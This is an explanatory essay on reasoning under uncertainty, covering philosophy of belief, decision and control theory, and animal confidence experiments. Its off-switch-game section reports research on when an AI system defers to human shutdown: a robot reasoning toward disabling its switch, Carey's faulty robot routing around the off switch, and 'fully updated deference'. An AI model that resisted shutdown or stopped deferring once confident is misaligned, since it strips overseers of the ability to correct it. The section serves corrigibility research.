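Jeffrey's solution assumes that scientists can report exactly what they believe, but advisers often have to choose from a short list of words or categories. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed as it stood, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She replaces his assumption that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses with a more general one about the form their reports must take. She also completes Rudner's reply by distinguishing private from public decisions. A scientist may hold a belief without deciding anything, but choosing what to tell a government is a decision that affects other people.

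Suppose a geologist has to describe a landslide as "likely" or "very likely", with the boundary at 90%, and her evidence supports a probability between 85% and 95%. If "very likely" would lead to an evacuation, she has to consider whether a needless evacuation would be worse than a missed one to choose sensibly between the words. Even if her belief is precise, the word she chooses may not tell readers what they need to know. If "likely" covers everything from 60% to 90%, a reader whose decision threshold is 80% can't tell from the word whether to act. The choice of boundaries therefore makes the scale more useful to some readers than to others.

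In this case the geologist could say "between 85% and 95%". The philosopher Gregor Betz defends the value-free ideal this way. He argues that scientists can state their uncertainty and weaken their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them, and that they don't always need probabilities to do it. His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave its authors. As Betz reads it, experts who can't agree on the probabilities of different values should give a range without probabilities, and those who can't agree on a range should give an order of magnitude. Scientists can also turn a doubtful assumption into a condition, as in "if infections without symptoms respond to the vaccine in the same way as infections with them, the vaccine reduces both".

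This is a better answer to Rudner's rejoinder than Jeffrey's. If the hedged claim is about as certain as "coal burns", a scientist can accept it without worrying about the consequences of a mistake, because a mistake is so unlikely. But weaker claims are less useful. "The sea will rise by between zero and ten metres" is very safe, but a town can't use it to decide how high to build a sea wall. A narrower range would help the town more but is more likely to be wrong, so the scientist has to decide how much risk of error to accept for a more informative claim.

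If the scientist can estimate probabilities and the town can use them, publishing several ranges, each with a probability, would let the town choose for itself. Jeffrey's separation of belief from the consequences of error works well in that case. Steele's argument is strongest when the report has to be too crude to keep the two separate.

### Whether stakes change what someone knows

Pragmatic encroachment extends the dispute from science to everyday knowledge. It is the view that whether someone knows something can depend on practical matters, such as what would happen if they acted on it and were wrong. Some philosophers say the same about belief.

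The best-known examples are the bank cases, which Jason Stanley used to argue for encroachment. In one version, Hannah wants to pay in her wages on a Friday afternoon, but the queue is long. She remembers being at the bank on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she says she knows it will be open tomorrow and drives home. In the other version, she has the same memory, but a bill is due soon and her account is nearly empty. It then seems right for her to say that she doesn't know whether the bank will be open.

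Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, describe two cases that differ in how much harm a mistake would do. In both, Hannah tells Sarah that the peanut butter sandwich is on the left of the fridge, the tuna in the middle, and the almond butter on the right. In the first case, a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, and Sarah gives her the sandwich on the right. In the second, the visitor is Sarah's nephew, who would die if he ate peanuts and only slightly prefers almond butter to tuna. Sarah can recognise the tuna by sight but can't tell the other two apart, so she gives him the tuna. Her evidence about the sandwich on the right is the same in both cases, but many people would say that she knows what it is only in the first.

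The usual argument for encroachment connects knowledge to action. If you know something, it seems you can rely on it in your reasoning, and if you can rely on it, you can act as if it were true. Sarah can't rationally act as if the sandwich on the right were almond butter when her nephew's life is at stake, so she doesn't know that it is. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend a principle of this kind. Ross and Schroeder assume such a principle for the sake of argument and ask what would explain it.

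The obvious reply is that stakes change only what Sarah should do. Suppose she is 98% confident about the sandwich in both cases. If a mistake with her friend is as bad as getting it right is good, she needs to be more than 50% confident, so she should hand it over. If killing her nephew is 100,000 times as bad as giving him his preferred sandwich is good, she needs to be more than 99.999% confident, so she should choose the tuna. Decision theory gives the right answer in both cases without using the concept of knowledge. Sarah might know what the sandwich is in both cases but need more than knowledge before risking a life. Other philosophers, including Keith DeRose and Stewart Cohen, think the standard for using the word "know" varies with the conversation.

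Encroachment still has some support, because it is odd to say "I know it's almond butter, but I won't risk it". But that is evidence about how people use the word "know", and Sarah chooses the tuna on all of these views. To show that stakes matter for belief in a way that affects behaviour, someone would need to explain what belief does that a degree of confidence doesn't.

On one view, believing something is just being confident enough to act on it, so belief requires more confidence when the stakes are higher. Brian Weatherson proposed a version of this view in 2005. Ross and Schroeder argue that it makes belief implausibly unstable. Their character Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. The view implies that offering her the bet would make her stop believing that steel is stronger, even though she has learned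 nothing new about steel.

The view also has trouble with claims that don't matter to anyone. Most people will never face a decision that depends on whether Salvador Dalí's moustache was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long, so any degree of confidence in that claim is enough to act on it. A simple version of the view then implies that they believe both the claim and its opposite. Weatherson added conditions to avoid this, but Ross and Schroeder show that his version still implies that people believe some irrelevant claims they think are only barely more likely than not.

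In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) says he was mistaken to define belief by the results of deliberation and should have looked at what goes into it. He quotes Julia Staffel, who says that someone who relies on a belief in their reasoning rules out the possibility that it is false, while someone who reasons with a high probability leaves that possibility open.

Another way to let stakes affect belief starts from permissivism, the view that more than one attitude can be reasonable on the same evidence. In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) also let practical factors shift a kind of threshold for belief, though not in the way encroachment does. They discuss a case where the belief itself seems harmful. You go to a reception and resist drinking, but a speaker spills wine on your sleeve. Your spouse smells it and thinks you have started drinking again. You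 might reasonably feel wronged even if your spouse never says a word, so it would be too late to consider the harm only when someone acts.

### Treating a claim as true by default

Ross and Schroeder's own account starts from the fact that people can't calculate with every probability they have. In their example, Renzo has to return a DVD within twenty minutes. The express train costs $3 and will get him there in time. Another train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of missing his stop, in which case he will also pay a $5 fine. The cheaper train therefore costs $4.50 on average, so he takes the express.

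Renzo has ignored many possibilities. For example, there might be a one in 10,000 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. Including it doubles the number of cases in his calculation and changes the average costs to $4.5002 and $3.0003. He could also add the chances that fares have gone up, that the train is late, or that somebody robs him. Twenty such yes-or-no possibilities have more than a million combinations, and he couldn't work through them all before the shop closed.

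So he treats some uncertain claims as true, meaning that he compares his options as he would if he were supposing those claims to be true. He can't decide each time whether to do this, because that decision would also involve uncertain claims. He would have to either consider all of them, which is the task he was trying to avoid, or treat some of them as true, which would require another decision. At some point he has to simplify automatically.

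This habit would be dangerous if nothing could interrupt it, because Sarah would then give her nephew the sandwich on the right. Ross and Schroeder therefore propose that believing something involves an automatic tendency to treat it as true in reasoning, which gives way when the consequences of a mistake are salient. In the high-stakes case, Sarah goes back to treating the claim about the sandwich as merely probable. She needn't stop believing it, and once her nephew has gone home she can rely on it again without relearning it.

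On this account, belief takes more than a high degree of confidence. Ross and Schroeder imagine Quirin, who treats claims as true when he is between 99% and 99.9999% confident in them, but always allows for error when he is more confident than that. If belief required only enough confidence, Quirin would also believe the claims in the higher range, though he never takes them for granted. The account also explains why it makes sense to tell someone with a false belief that they were wrong. Someone who only gave the claim a 99% chance could fairly reply that they had allowed for the other 1%.

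It also explains how stakes could affect knowledge without changing anyone's confidence. Ross and Schroeder suggest that to know something, you have to be justified in actively believing it in your current situation. Actively believing it involves treating it as true, which Sarah would be wrong to do with her nephew in the kitchen. So she doesn't know the sandwich is almond butter, though she still believes it is and is as confident as before.

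They offer one possible test of which habits are rational: a set of beliefs is rational only to the extent that it comes from rules that best balance saving mental effort against reaching good conclusions. The cost of error helps determine that balance because it is part of what makes a conclusion good or bad.

### Whether a limited reasoner needs built-in uncertainty

A reasoner's final confidence can be misleading if it ignores the chance that an assumption is wrong. Suppose a doctor is asked whether two medicines are safe together and assumes that the patient isn't pregnant, which is 95% likely. On that assumption, the doctor is 95% confident that the combination is safe. If it is always dangerous in pregnancy, the probability that it is safe for this patient is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The decision threshold for the two medicines was 91%, so the doctor's stated confidence would justify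 answering even though the actual probability is too low.

Recalibration could lower the 95% to 90% if such assumptions fail at a steady rate. But the corrected score would only give the doctor a reason to abstain, when it would be better to ask the patient whether she is pregnant. To do that, the doctor has to know which assumption to check.

A defender of external rules could again ask for more scores, this time one for each assumption. Someone else could read them, notice that one assumption was both doubtful and dangerous, and send the doctor back to check it. This fits Ross and Schroeder's account quite well, because Sarah can fall back on her 98% only if she still has it. A system that replaced every high probability with "true" and kept no record of the original numbers would have nothing to fall back on when the stakes rose. A reasoner may therefore need this metadata to take things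 for granted safely.

However, the list can't be complete. The default saves effort by letting the reasoner ignore most of the ways it could be wrong, and listing them all would take much of that effort. The costs of error therefore have to affect the reasoning while the reasoner is deciding what to ignore.

This is a good argument for building uncertainty into the process, but it doesn't show that the reasoner has to work out for itself how serious a mistake would be. Sarah can choose the tuna because she already knows about the allergy when she opens the fridge, and a note from her sister would have served just as well. Similarly, someone could tell a reasoner the stakes at the start and leave it to check more of its assumptions when they are high.

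The default also protects people only from risks they notice. If nobody has told Sarah about the allergy, she will hand over the sandwich on the right. She could check every assumption for hidden dangers, but that would bring back the endless calculation. Whatever interrupts the default has to be quick and easy, so it will sometimes miss a danger.

Ross and Schroeder say that their arguments depend on the limits of human minds and may not hold for very different believers. They think people with unlimited mental resources could reason with probabilities alone and would not need beliefs of this kind. A computer can include Renzo's ticket scanner in the calculation almost instantly, so it has no reason to take the scanner for granted. But 100 yes-or-no possibilities have about 10³⁰ combinations, and unless the problem's structure lets the computer handle the possibilities separately, it too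 will have to ignore some of them.

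## When uncertainty changes the best action

Some uncertainty doesn't change the best action, so even a reasoner with unlimited computing power can safely ignore it. A system that acts the same way whether it is sure or unsure may therefore be reckless, or it may be facing a decision where the best action is the same either way.

Suppose a caterer expects 100 guests at an event and must decide how many meals to cook. The standard deviation of the guest count, which measures how far it typically falls from the average, might be 2 or 10. Whether the caterer should cook a different number of meals when less sure of the count depends on what a mistake costs.

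### When only the average matters

Suppose the cost is the square of the error, so that being out by four meals in either direction is four times as bad as being out by two. If the caterer cooks a meals, and the number of guests has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected cost is

(a − μ)² + σ².

The caterer controls only the first part, and can make it zero by cooking μ meals. The best number is therefore 100 meals whether the standard deviation is 2 or 10, although the expected cost rises from 4 to 100. Knowing the standard deviation helps the caterer predict the cost, but not decide how many meals to cook.

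The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1956 that some long sequences of decisions have the same property, which he called certainty equivalence. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) considers a policy maker who acts in several periods and learns more along the way. Under some conditions, the best first action is the one the policy maker would choose if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. As QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* explains, this justifies first finding the best plan as if the future were known, then putting in forecasts wherever the plan needs a number that isn't available yet. Bricker's *QCLD Intro* describes such a model for a factory whose managers choose how much to produce and how many people to employ.

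Engineers rely on the same result in linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, where the system responds in proportion to the controller's actions, the costs are quadratic, and the noise follows a normal distribution. For a heating system of this kind with an unreliable thermometer, the best design combines an estimator, which works out the likely temperature, with a controller, which treats that estimate as the true temperature. Engineers can design the two parts independently, a result called the separation principle.

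The estimator still uses uncertainty. Suppose it predicts 20 degrees, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 4, and the thermometer reads 23. If the thermometer's error has a variance of 1, the estimator gives the reading a weight of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and estimates 22.4 degrees. If the thermometer's variance is 16, the weight is 0.2 and the estimate is 20.6. The controller turns the heating down much further for the first estimate than for the second, although it never receives either variance. Changing the thermometer's variance therefore affects the heating, while changing only the uncertainty attached to the final estimate does not.

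All this assumes the controller can't affect how much uncertainty there is. Suppose the room needs to warm by 10 degrees, and each unit of heating warms it by 1 degree on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the controller uses u units, the expected squared error is (10 − u)² + 0.25u², which is smallest at u = 8, where it equals 20. A controller based only on the heater's average effect would use 10 units, with an expected squared error of 25. The best action now depends on the standard deviation, even though the controller is still minimizing squared error, because each extra unit of heating makes the result less predictable.

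The separation can also fail when two controllers have different information. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen described a problem in which one controller observes a system's state exactly but is penalized for changing it, while a second can change it without penalty but observes it through noise. The dynamics are linear, the penalties are quadratic, and the noise is normally distributed, yet some nonlinear rules outperform the best linear ones. The first controller does better by moving the system to states that the second can easily tell apart, so its actions also give the second controller information.

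With other kinds of loss, acting on the average can be a serious mistake. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* give an example in which a quantity is nearly always −1 but has a small chance of being enormous. Suppose it is −1 with 99% probability and 99 with 1% probability, so its mean is 0. The only actions are −1 and +1, and the loss is the distance between the action and the outcome. Both actions are equally far from the mean, so a rule that uses only the mean could choose either, even though the expected loss is 1 for −1 and 2.96 for +1.

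### When errors in one direction cost more

Suppose instead that each guest who goes without a meal costs the caterer nine times as much as each spare meal. Cooking one more meal saves 9 if a guest needs it and wastes 1 if not, so it is worth cooking as long as the chance of needing it is more than one in ten. The caterer should stop at the number that has a 90% chance of being enough, because 9/(9 + 1) = 90%. This is the same formula as the threshold for answering when λ = 9.

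If the number of guests follows a normal distribution, the 90th percentile is about 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The best number of meals therefore rises with the caterer's uncertainty, even if the average forecast stays at 100.

| Standard deviation | Best number of meals | Expected cost at that number | Expected cost of cooking 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102.6 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 17.5 | 39.9 |

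Ignoring the uncertainty more than doubles the expected cost in both rows. A fixed safety margin doesn't solve the problem. If the caterer always cooked 12.8 extra meals, the expected cost would be about 12.8 when the standard deviation is 2, which is higher than if the caterer ignored the uncertainty and cooked 100.

If a forecaster supplied only the average, the caterer couldn't find the best number of meals. Adding the standard deviation would give the caterer everything needed to find it, and the forecaster wouldn't have to know what a meal costs or how bad it is to leave a guest hungry. The uncertainty has to change the action here, but metadata combined with an external rule is enough for that.

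### When the system can check first

Checking before answering is often better than abstaining, but how much a check is worth depends heavily on the cost of error.

As before, let a correct answer score 1, a wrong one −λ and abstaining 0. Suppose the system is 80% confident in its answer, and a check would show for certain whether that answer is right but wouldn't supply the correct one if it's wrong. The system would answer in the 80% of cases where the check confirmed its answer and abstain in the rest, so its expected score with the check is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

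Without the check, the system scores 0.8 − 0.2λ on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. If the error penalty λ is 10, it should abstain, so the check adds 0.8. If λ is 0.1, it should answer, which scores 0.78 on average, so the check adds only 0.02.

| Cost of error (λ) | Best choice without a check | Its value | Value with a perfect check | What the check adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | answer | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
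| 1 | answer | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | either | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | abstain | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last column is the value of information, which Ronald Howard developed in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. It is the expected utility of deciding with the information, minus the expected utility of the best decision without it, so it is zero if the information couldn't change the decision. A decision maker shouldn't get the information if the money, time or annoyance to other people involved would reduce expected utility by more than this.

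For confidence p, the value of this check is the smaller of p and λ(1 − p). If the system would otherwise have answered, the check prevents errors, for an expected gain of λ(1 − p). If it would otherwise have abstained, the check lets it give correct answers, for an expected gain of p. When λ = 10, the check adds 0.5 at 50% confidence, 0.9 at 91% and 0.1 at 99%. It is therefore most valuable at the decision threshold rather than where the system is least sure. Always checking the least confident answers would waste effort on answers that are probably wrong and that the system could simply withhold.

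Real checks make mistakes too. Suppose this one is right 90% of the time. Its approval raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to 97%, and its rejection lowers it to 31%. With λ = 10, the system should answer only after approval, and the check adds 0.52. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 9%, so the system should answer even after a rejection, and the check adds nothing even though it changes the system's confidence.

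The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal decision maker. After learning something, they can still choose whatever they would have chosen before, and they switch only if they expect another action to be better. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out the conditions this result requires. The decision maker must maximise expected utility and be certain to update correctly, by replacing each probability with the probability given the new evidence. Learning must not change their options or what they value. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can have good reason to refuse even free evidence, because it might be misleading.

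An external rule can determine whether a single check is worth running, using only the confidence score, the harm an error would cause, the check's accuracy, and the resources it uses. This calculation becomes harder when the system has to act to learn.

### When actions affect what the system learns

Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied the problem of a controller that has to steer a system while learning how it responds. He called this dual control. An action that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other.

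Suppose a controller has two moves to bring a needle from 10 to 0. After each move, it receives a penalty equal to the square of the needle's distance from 0. Turning a dial moves the needle by the amount turned, but in an unknown direction, and the controller assigns each direction a 50% probability. The dial's average effect is zero, so a controller that uses only this average to choose its moves has no reason to turn the dial.

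A controller that accounts for the uncertainty but plans only one move ahead won't turn the dial either. Turning it by u would leave the needle at 10 + u or 10 − u, and the average of the squares is 100 + u², which is lowest when u = 0. Both controllers leave the needle at 10 and incur a penalty of 100 on each of the two moves. A controller that plans two moves ahead can turn the dial by 1, for an expected penalty of 101, and observe which way the needle moves. It then moves the needle to 0, so its expected total is 101 instead of 200.

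A program that blocks low-confidence actions would also fail here. Abstaining is usually the cautious choice, but if the program forbade any turn until the controller was 80% confident of the direction, the controller would never get the evidence that could raise its confidence.

If the needle also moved at random, the controller would need a bigger turn to learn anything, and the test would have a bigger downside. Finding the best plan means considering every possible result of each action and what the controller would do after each one. With more than a few steps, this is usually far too much to compute, so engineers use approximations.

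One of the simplest methods is posterior sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between medical treatments. The "posterior" is the set of probabilities someone holds after seeing the evidence. For each patient, the doctor randomly draws a possible success rate for each treatment, with more likely rates drawn more often, and uses the treatment with the higher draw. A treatment that might be excellent therefore gets some trials, even if its expected success rate is low.

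Suppose an old treatment has cured half of many thousands of patients, and nobody has tried a new one. Every success rate for the new treatment, from 0 to 100%, seems equally likely. A doctor using this method would begin by giving the new treatment to half the patients. If it cured eight of the first ten, the doctor would then give it to about 97% of patients, and if it cured only three, to about 11%. The doctor doesn't need a separate rule for when to stop experimenting.

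The example also shows why one confidence score for each output isn't enough. The next patient has a 50% chance of recovering with either treatment, and both scores could be perfectly calibrated. But the doctor would learn almost nothing from using the old treatment again, and could discover that the new one is better by trying it. Giving two patients the old treatment cures one on average. If the doctor tries the new treatment first and repeats it only if it works, the average is about 1.08, because a success raises the new treatment's estimated recovery rate to two-thirds. The gain is larger when more patients can benefit from what the doctor learns.

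Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more evidence could remove it, and aleatoric otherwise. A module could report the two separately, or report how likely each possible success rate is, and a planner could use either report to choose treatments. The modules would still be separate, and the one that estimates success rates wouldn't need to use any measure of how bad it is for a patient to stay ill. But the planner would have to account for how its choices will change the next report. If it treats each report as final, it can go on choosing the worse treatment indefinitely. This is a better argument for building uncertainty into the decision process than the one about meals.

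### When the system is unsure of its goal

A system may also be unsure how good its actions would be for the people it serves. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied whether this uncertainty could give a system a reason to let people switch it off. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose utility to a human is U. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off (which has utility 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximize the human's utility but doesn't know U. The human knows U and allows the action only if U is at least 0.

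Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Acting at once is worth 1.00. If the robot waits, the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm, which happens about 31% of the time. Those blocked actions would have cost 1.28 each on average, so blocking them saves about 0.40. Waiting is therefore worth about 1.40. In symbols, its value is

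μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, this comes to 0.69 + 0.70, or 1.40 before rounding the parts.

Neth gives an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which a robot called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average, and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure she would like the hotel, asking is only slightly better, at 40.5 compared with 40 for booking immediately.

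An agent could report its uncertainty about U perfectly and get none of this benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn more about its goal behaves the same if it replaces all the possible goals with their average. A robot that prints "mean 1, standard deviation 2" and then maximises the mean acts at once and gets 1.00. To get 1.40, it has to use the human's decision as evidence about U. If it treated shutdown as random, as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, a 31% chance of shutdown would make waiting worth only 0.69, and it would have a reason to disable the switch.

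A designer could also get 1.40 by requiring human approval for every action, whatever the robot's beliefs. This is another external rule, and it works as long as the robot can't get round it. If the uncertainty is built into the robot's goal, the robot has no reason to try. That advantage matters most for a system capable of defeating the rule, but it depends on some strong assumptions.

#### Human error and private information

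If the human presses the wrong button a fraction e of the time, regardless of the stakes, waiting is worth about 1.40 − 1.79e in the example with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The robot should therefore wait only if the human errs less than about 22% of the time. The limit is much lower when Rob is 90% sure about the hotel. Rob should then book without asking if it would mishear Alice's answer more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth uses this kind of misheard signal to show that even an agent that values information may not defer.

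Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They find that the robot's gain from waiting is

σ² × (how steeply the chance of approval rises with U) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain, and less when the human's choices have little to do with U. In a version of the game where the robot has noisy information about its customers, it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so making it as unsure as possible would make it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also warns that a robot that is too unsure will wait for permission so often that it isn't much use.

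Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) says that a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. They prove that always obeying is optimal only if the human's orders are always the best ones. In their simulations, a robot that learned its owner's preferences from orders became less obedient over time, until it followed only the orders that were best for the owner. This is good behaviour if the robot has understood the owner correctly, but a robot that wrongly thinks the owner is making a mistake will disobey for the same reason.

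The human may also know less than the system. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an AI has code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows which version the code is for. Each combination is equally likely, and these are the utilities of running the code:

| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
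|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a human on version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is as likely to crash the computer as to work, and a human on version 2.0 should agree. Always asking is worth 1 on average. The AI can raise that average to 1.75 by asking only about version 2.0 code and running version 1.0 code without asking. So even a perfectly rational human and an AI with the same goal would choose a policy in which the AI sometimes acts without asking the human.

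If the AI could tell the human which code it has, the human could approve only the two good combinations, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed. But they also find cases where letting the AI share only part of what it knows makes the best policy less deferential than allowing no communication.

#### Wrong assumptions about what people want

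A robot's uncertainty helps only if it covers the mistake the robot is making. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which it does not. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a human wants while trying to provide it. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. The robot doesn't know which case it is in, so it has a reason to listen to the human. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

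The faulty robot is still uncertain, and its probabilities for the two cases are correct. But in both cases it values the action it chooses above the 1 it expects from the safe action and the 0 it expects from shutting down, so nothing the human says can change its choice. It causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all games. Since the human can never gain more than 2, these losses make the average result negative, whatever instructions the human gives.

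Carey then adds a simple rule that the robot must shut down when told to. The human can now tell it to take the safe action, and shut it down if it disobeys. This earns 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. In this game the external rule succeeds where the built-in uncertainty fails, because the rule doesn't depend on the part of the program that contains the error. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the off switch, it takes that route, and the average result becomes negative again.

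One reply is to make the robot uncertain about more things. Milli and colleagues found that a robot was less obedient than it should have been when its model of its owner left out something the owner cared about, and more obedient when the model included irrelevant things. It is therefore safer for the model to include too much than too little. Carey doubts that this can solve the whole problem, since the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact reasoning about so many possibilities is intractable.

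Another reply is to stop relying on uncertainty to produce deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives deference a higher priority than the agent's task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. The paper proves that the agent will be corrigible for a single step, but also that a corrigible agent isn't necessarily beneficial, so people would still have to notice when something was going wrong.

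#### What happens when the agent has learned enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a different objection, which he calls "fully updated deference". The agent defers because the human knows something about the goal that it doesn't. By watching people, it may eventually learn everything their behaviour can teach it. It may still be unsure what they want, but asking won't help, so it can choose the action that does best on average across the remaining possibilities and has no further reason to let anyone stop it.

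In the off-switch game, an agent's reason to defer can disappear quickly as its uncertainty falls. If the mean stays at 1 and the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5, the benefit of waiting falls from 0.40 to about 0.004. The agent would then calculate that a human who makes a mistake once in a hundred times would do more harm than good by intervening.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another way to find out what people want could disable the off switch, learn the answer and then decide. If what it learned were as good as the human's own knowledge, this plan would also be worth 1.40 in the example, and it would be worth more than waiting if the human sometimes made mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats deference as depending on both how well calibrated the agent is and where it can get its information. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* adds that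 the original result assumes a single round and free feedback. In the hotel example where Rob is 90% sure, asking adds only 0.5, so even slightly annoying Alice could cancel the benefit.

Defenders of the approach reply that an agent that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs an off switch. The dangerous agent is one that has become confident in the wrong goal. On this view, fully updated deference and Carey's problem are the same problem, and the solution is to give the agent assumptions from which it will learn the right goal. This is a fair reply, but it gives up much of what made the off-switch game attractive. People wanted the agent to defer in case its designers had made a mistake, but it now defers reliably only if they haven't made certain kinds of mistake.

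Uncertainty about the goal could still be useful for a while. A commenter in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that it matters only while there is something left to learn, but doesn't find fully updated deference a compelling objection. Others think the approach could make somewhat more capable systems safe to use while researchers look for something better. For that to work, the agent has to keep deferring for as long as people can usefully correct it, and its designers would need to test whether it still defers when it is confident and wrong.

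## What confidence does in animals and people

Neuroscientists have silenced small parts of animals' brains and come close to changing the animals' confidence without changing their judgment. Such experiments show whether an animal's doubt affects what it does.

An animal can't state a percentage, so experimenters infer its confidence from what it is willing to give up. In an opt-out task, the animal can take a small, certain reward instead of gambling on its answer. In a waiting-time task, the animal answers and then waits for a reward that comes only if it was right. Longer waits indicate greater confidence.

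### Opting out and waiting

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, trained two rhesus monkeys to judge which way a patch of dots was moving. They made the task harder by having fewer dots move together or by showing the dots for as little as a tenth of a second. After a delay, the monkey looked at one of two targets to give its answer. It got a drink if it was correct, and no drink and a short time-out if it was wrong. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the delay, and choosing it always earned about 80% of the full reward.

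Under the threshold formula, a monkey that wants as much to drink as possible should opt out whenever it is less than 80% confident. Opting out is worth 0.8, and a wrong answer carries no penalty if we ignore the time-out.

The monkeys opted out more often when the motion was weak or brief. At almost every level of difficulty, they were also more accurate when they turned down the option to opt out than when they didn't have it. So even among equally difficult trials, they were picking out the ones on which they were more likely to be wrong, which they couldn't have done just by learning which displays were difficult. The same happened when the experimenters repeated exactly the same sequence of dots, so part of what made the monkeys unsure was variation in their own brains.

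Kiani and Shadlen also recorded 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which helps plan eye movements. Each neuron fired faster as evidence built up for one target and slower as it built up for the other. When the monkey was going to opt out, the firing rate tended to stay in between, even before the third target had appeared. The same neurons carried information about both the choice and the confidence in it. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that shortly before the monkey reports its choice, such neurons also carry information about whether that choice is correct.

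Recordings can't show that this signal causes a monkey to opt out. If choice and confidence share the same neurons, it may also be impossible to disturb one without the other. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that silencing neurons in an area that processes visual motion temporarily shifted both the monkeys' answers and their use of the sure bet. You would expect this if both depend on the same evidence.

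Experiments on rats provide better evidence. In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence* (2008), Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues had rats sort mixtures of two odours. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired as models of confidence predicted. The rats were also willing to wait longer for a reward when they should have been more confident.

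*Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (Lak, Costa and colleagues, 2014) measured how long ten rats would wait for a reward after making a choice. Each rat smelled a mixture of two odours and went to the left or right port to indicate which odour was stronger. If the choice was correct, water arrived after 0.5 to 8 seconds. If it was wrong, no water came, and the rat eventually left to start another trial. The experimenters also withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials to see how long a rat would wait when it had chosen correctly.

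The longer a rat waits without getting water, the more likely it is that it chose the wrong port. It should leave when it can expect more water per second from starting again. If C is its initial confidence, τ (tau) is the typical delay before the water comes, and κ (kappa) is the number of rewards per second it can expect elsewhere, the best time to wait is

τ × ln[C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ)].

In the experiment, τ was 1.5 seconds. If the rat can expect a reward every 7.5 seconds by moving on, it should wait 2.7 seconds at 60% confidence and 5.4 seconds at 90%. If it can expect one every 3.75 seconds, both waits should be about 1.5 seconds shorter. Confidence and the reward given up by waiting are separate inputs to this rule, as they are in the rule for answering questions.

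The rats' behaviour fitted the model well. For the same mixture, they were more accurate on the trials where they waited longer. Easier mixtures made them wait longer after correct choices but give up sooner after errors. If their waiting time had depended only on how easy the mixture was, they would have waited longer for easier mixtures whether they were right or wrong.

### Disturbing confidence but not the choice

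Komura and colleagues (2013), in *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, studied the pulvinar, a region deep in the brain involved in vision. When they silenced it, monkeys categorized what they saw just as well but opted out more often, apparently because they were less confident.

But an animal may also opt out more because its threshold has risen. If silencing the pulvinar made a sure reward worth 0.9 to a monkey instead of 0.8, the monkey would start opting out at 85% confidence without being any less confident. Lak and colleagues similarly object that the monkeys may have become less willing to take risks or less attentive.

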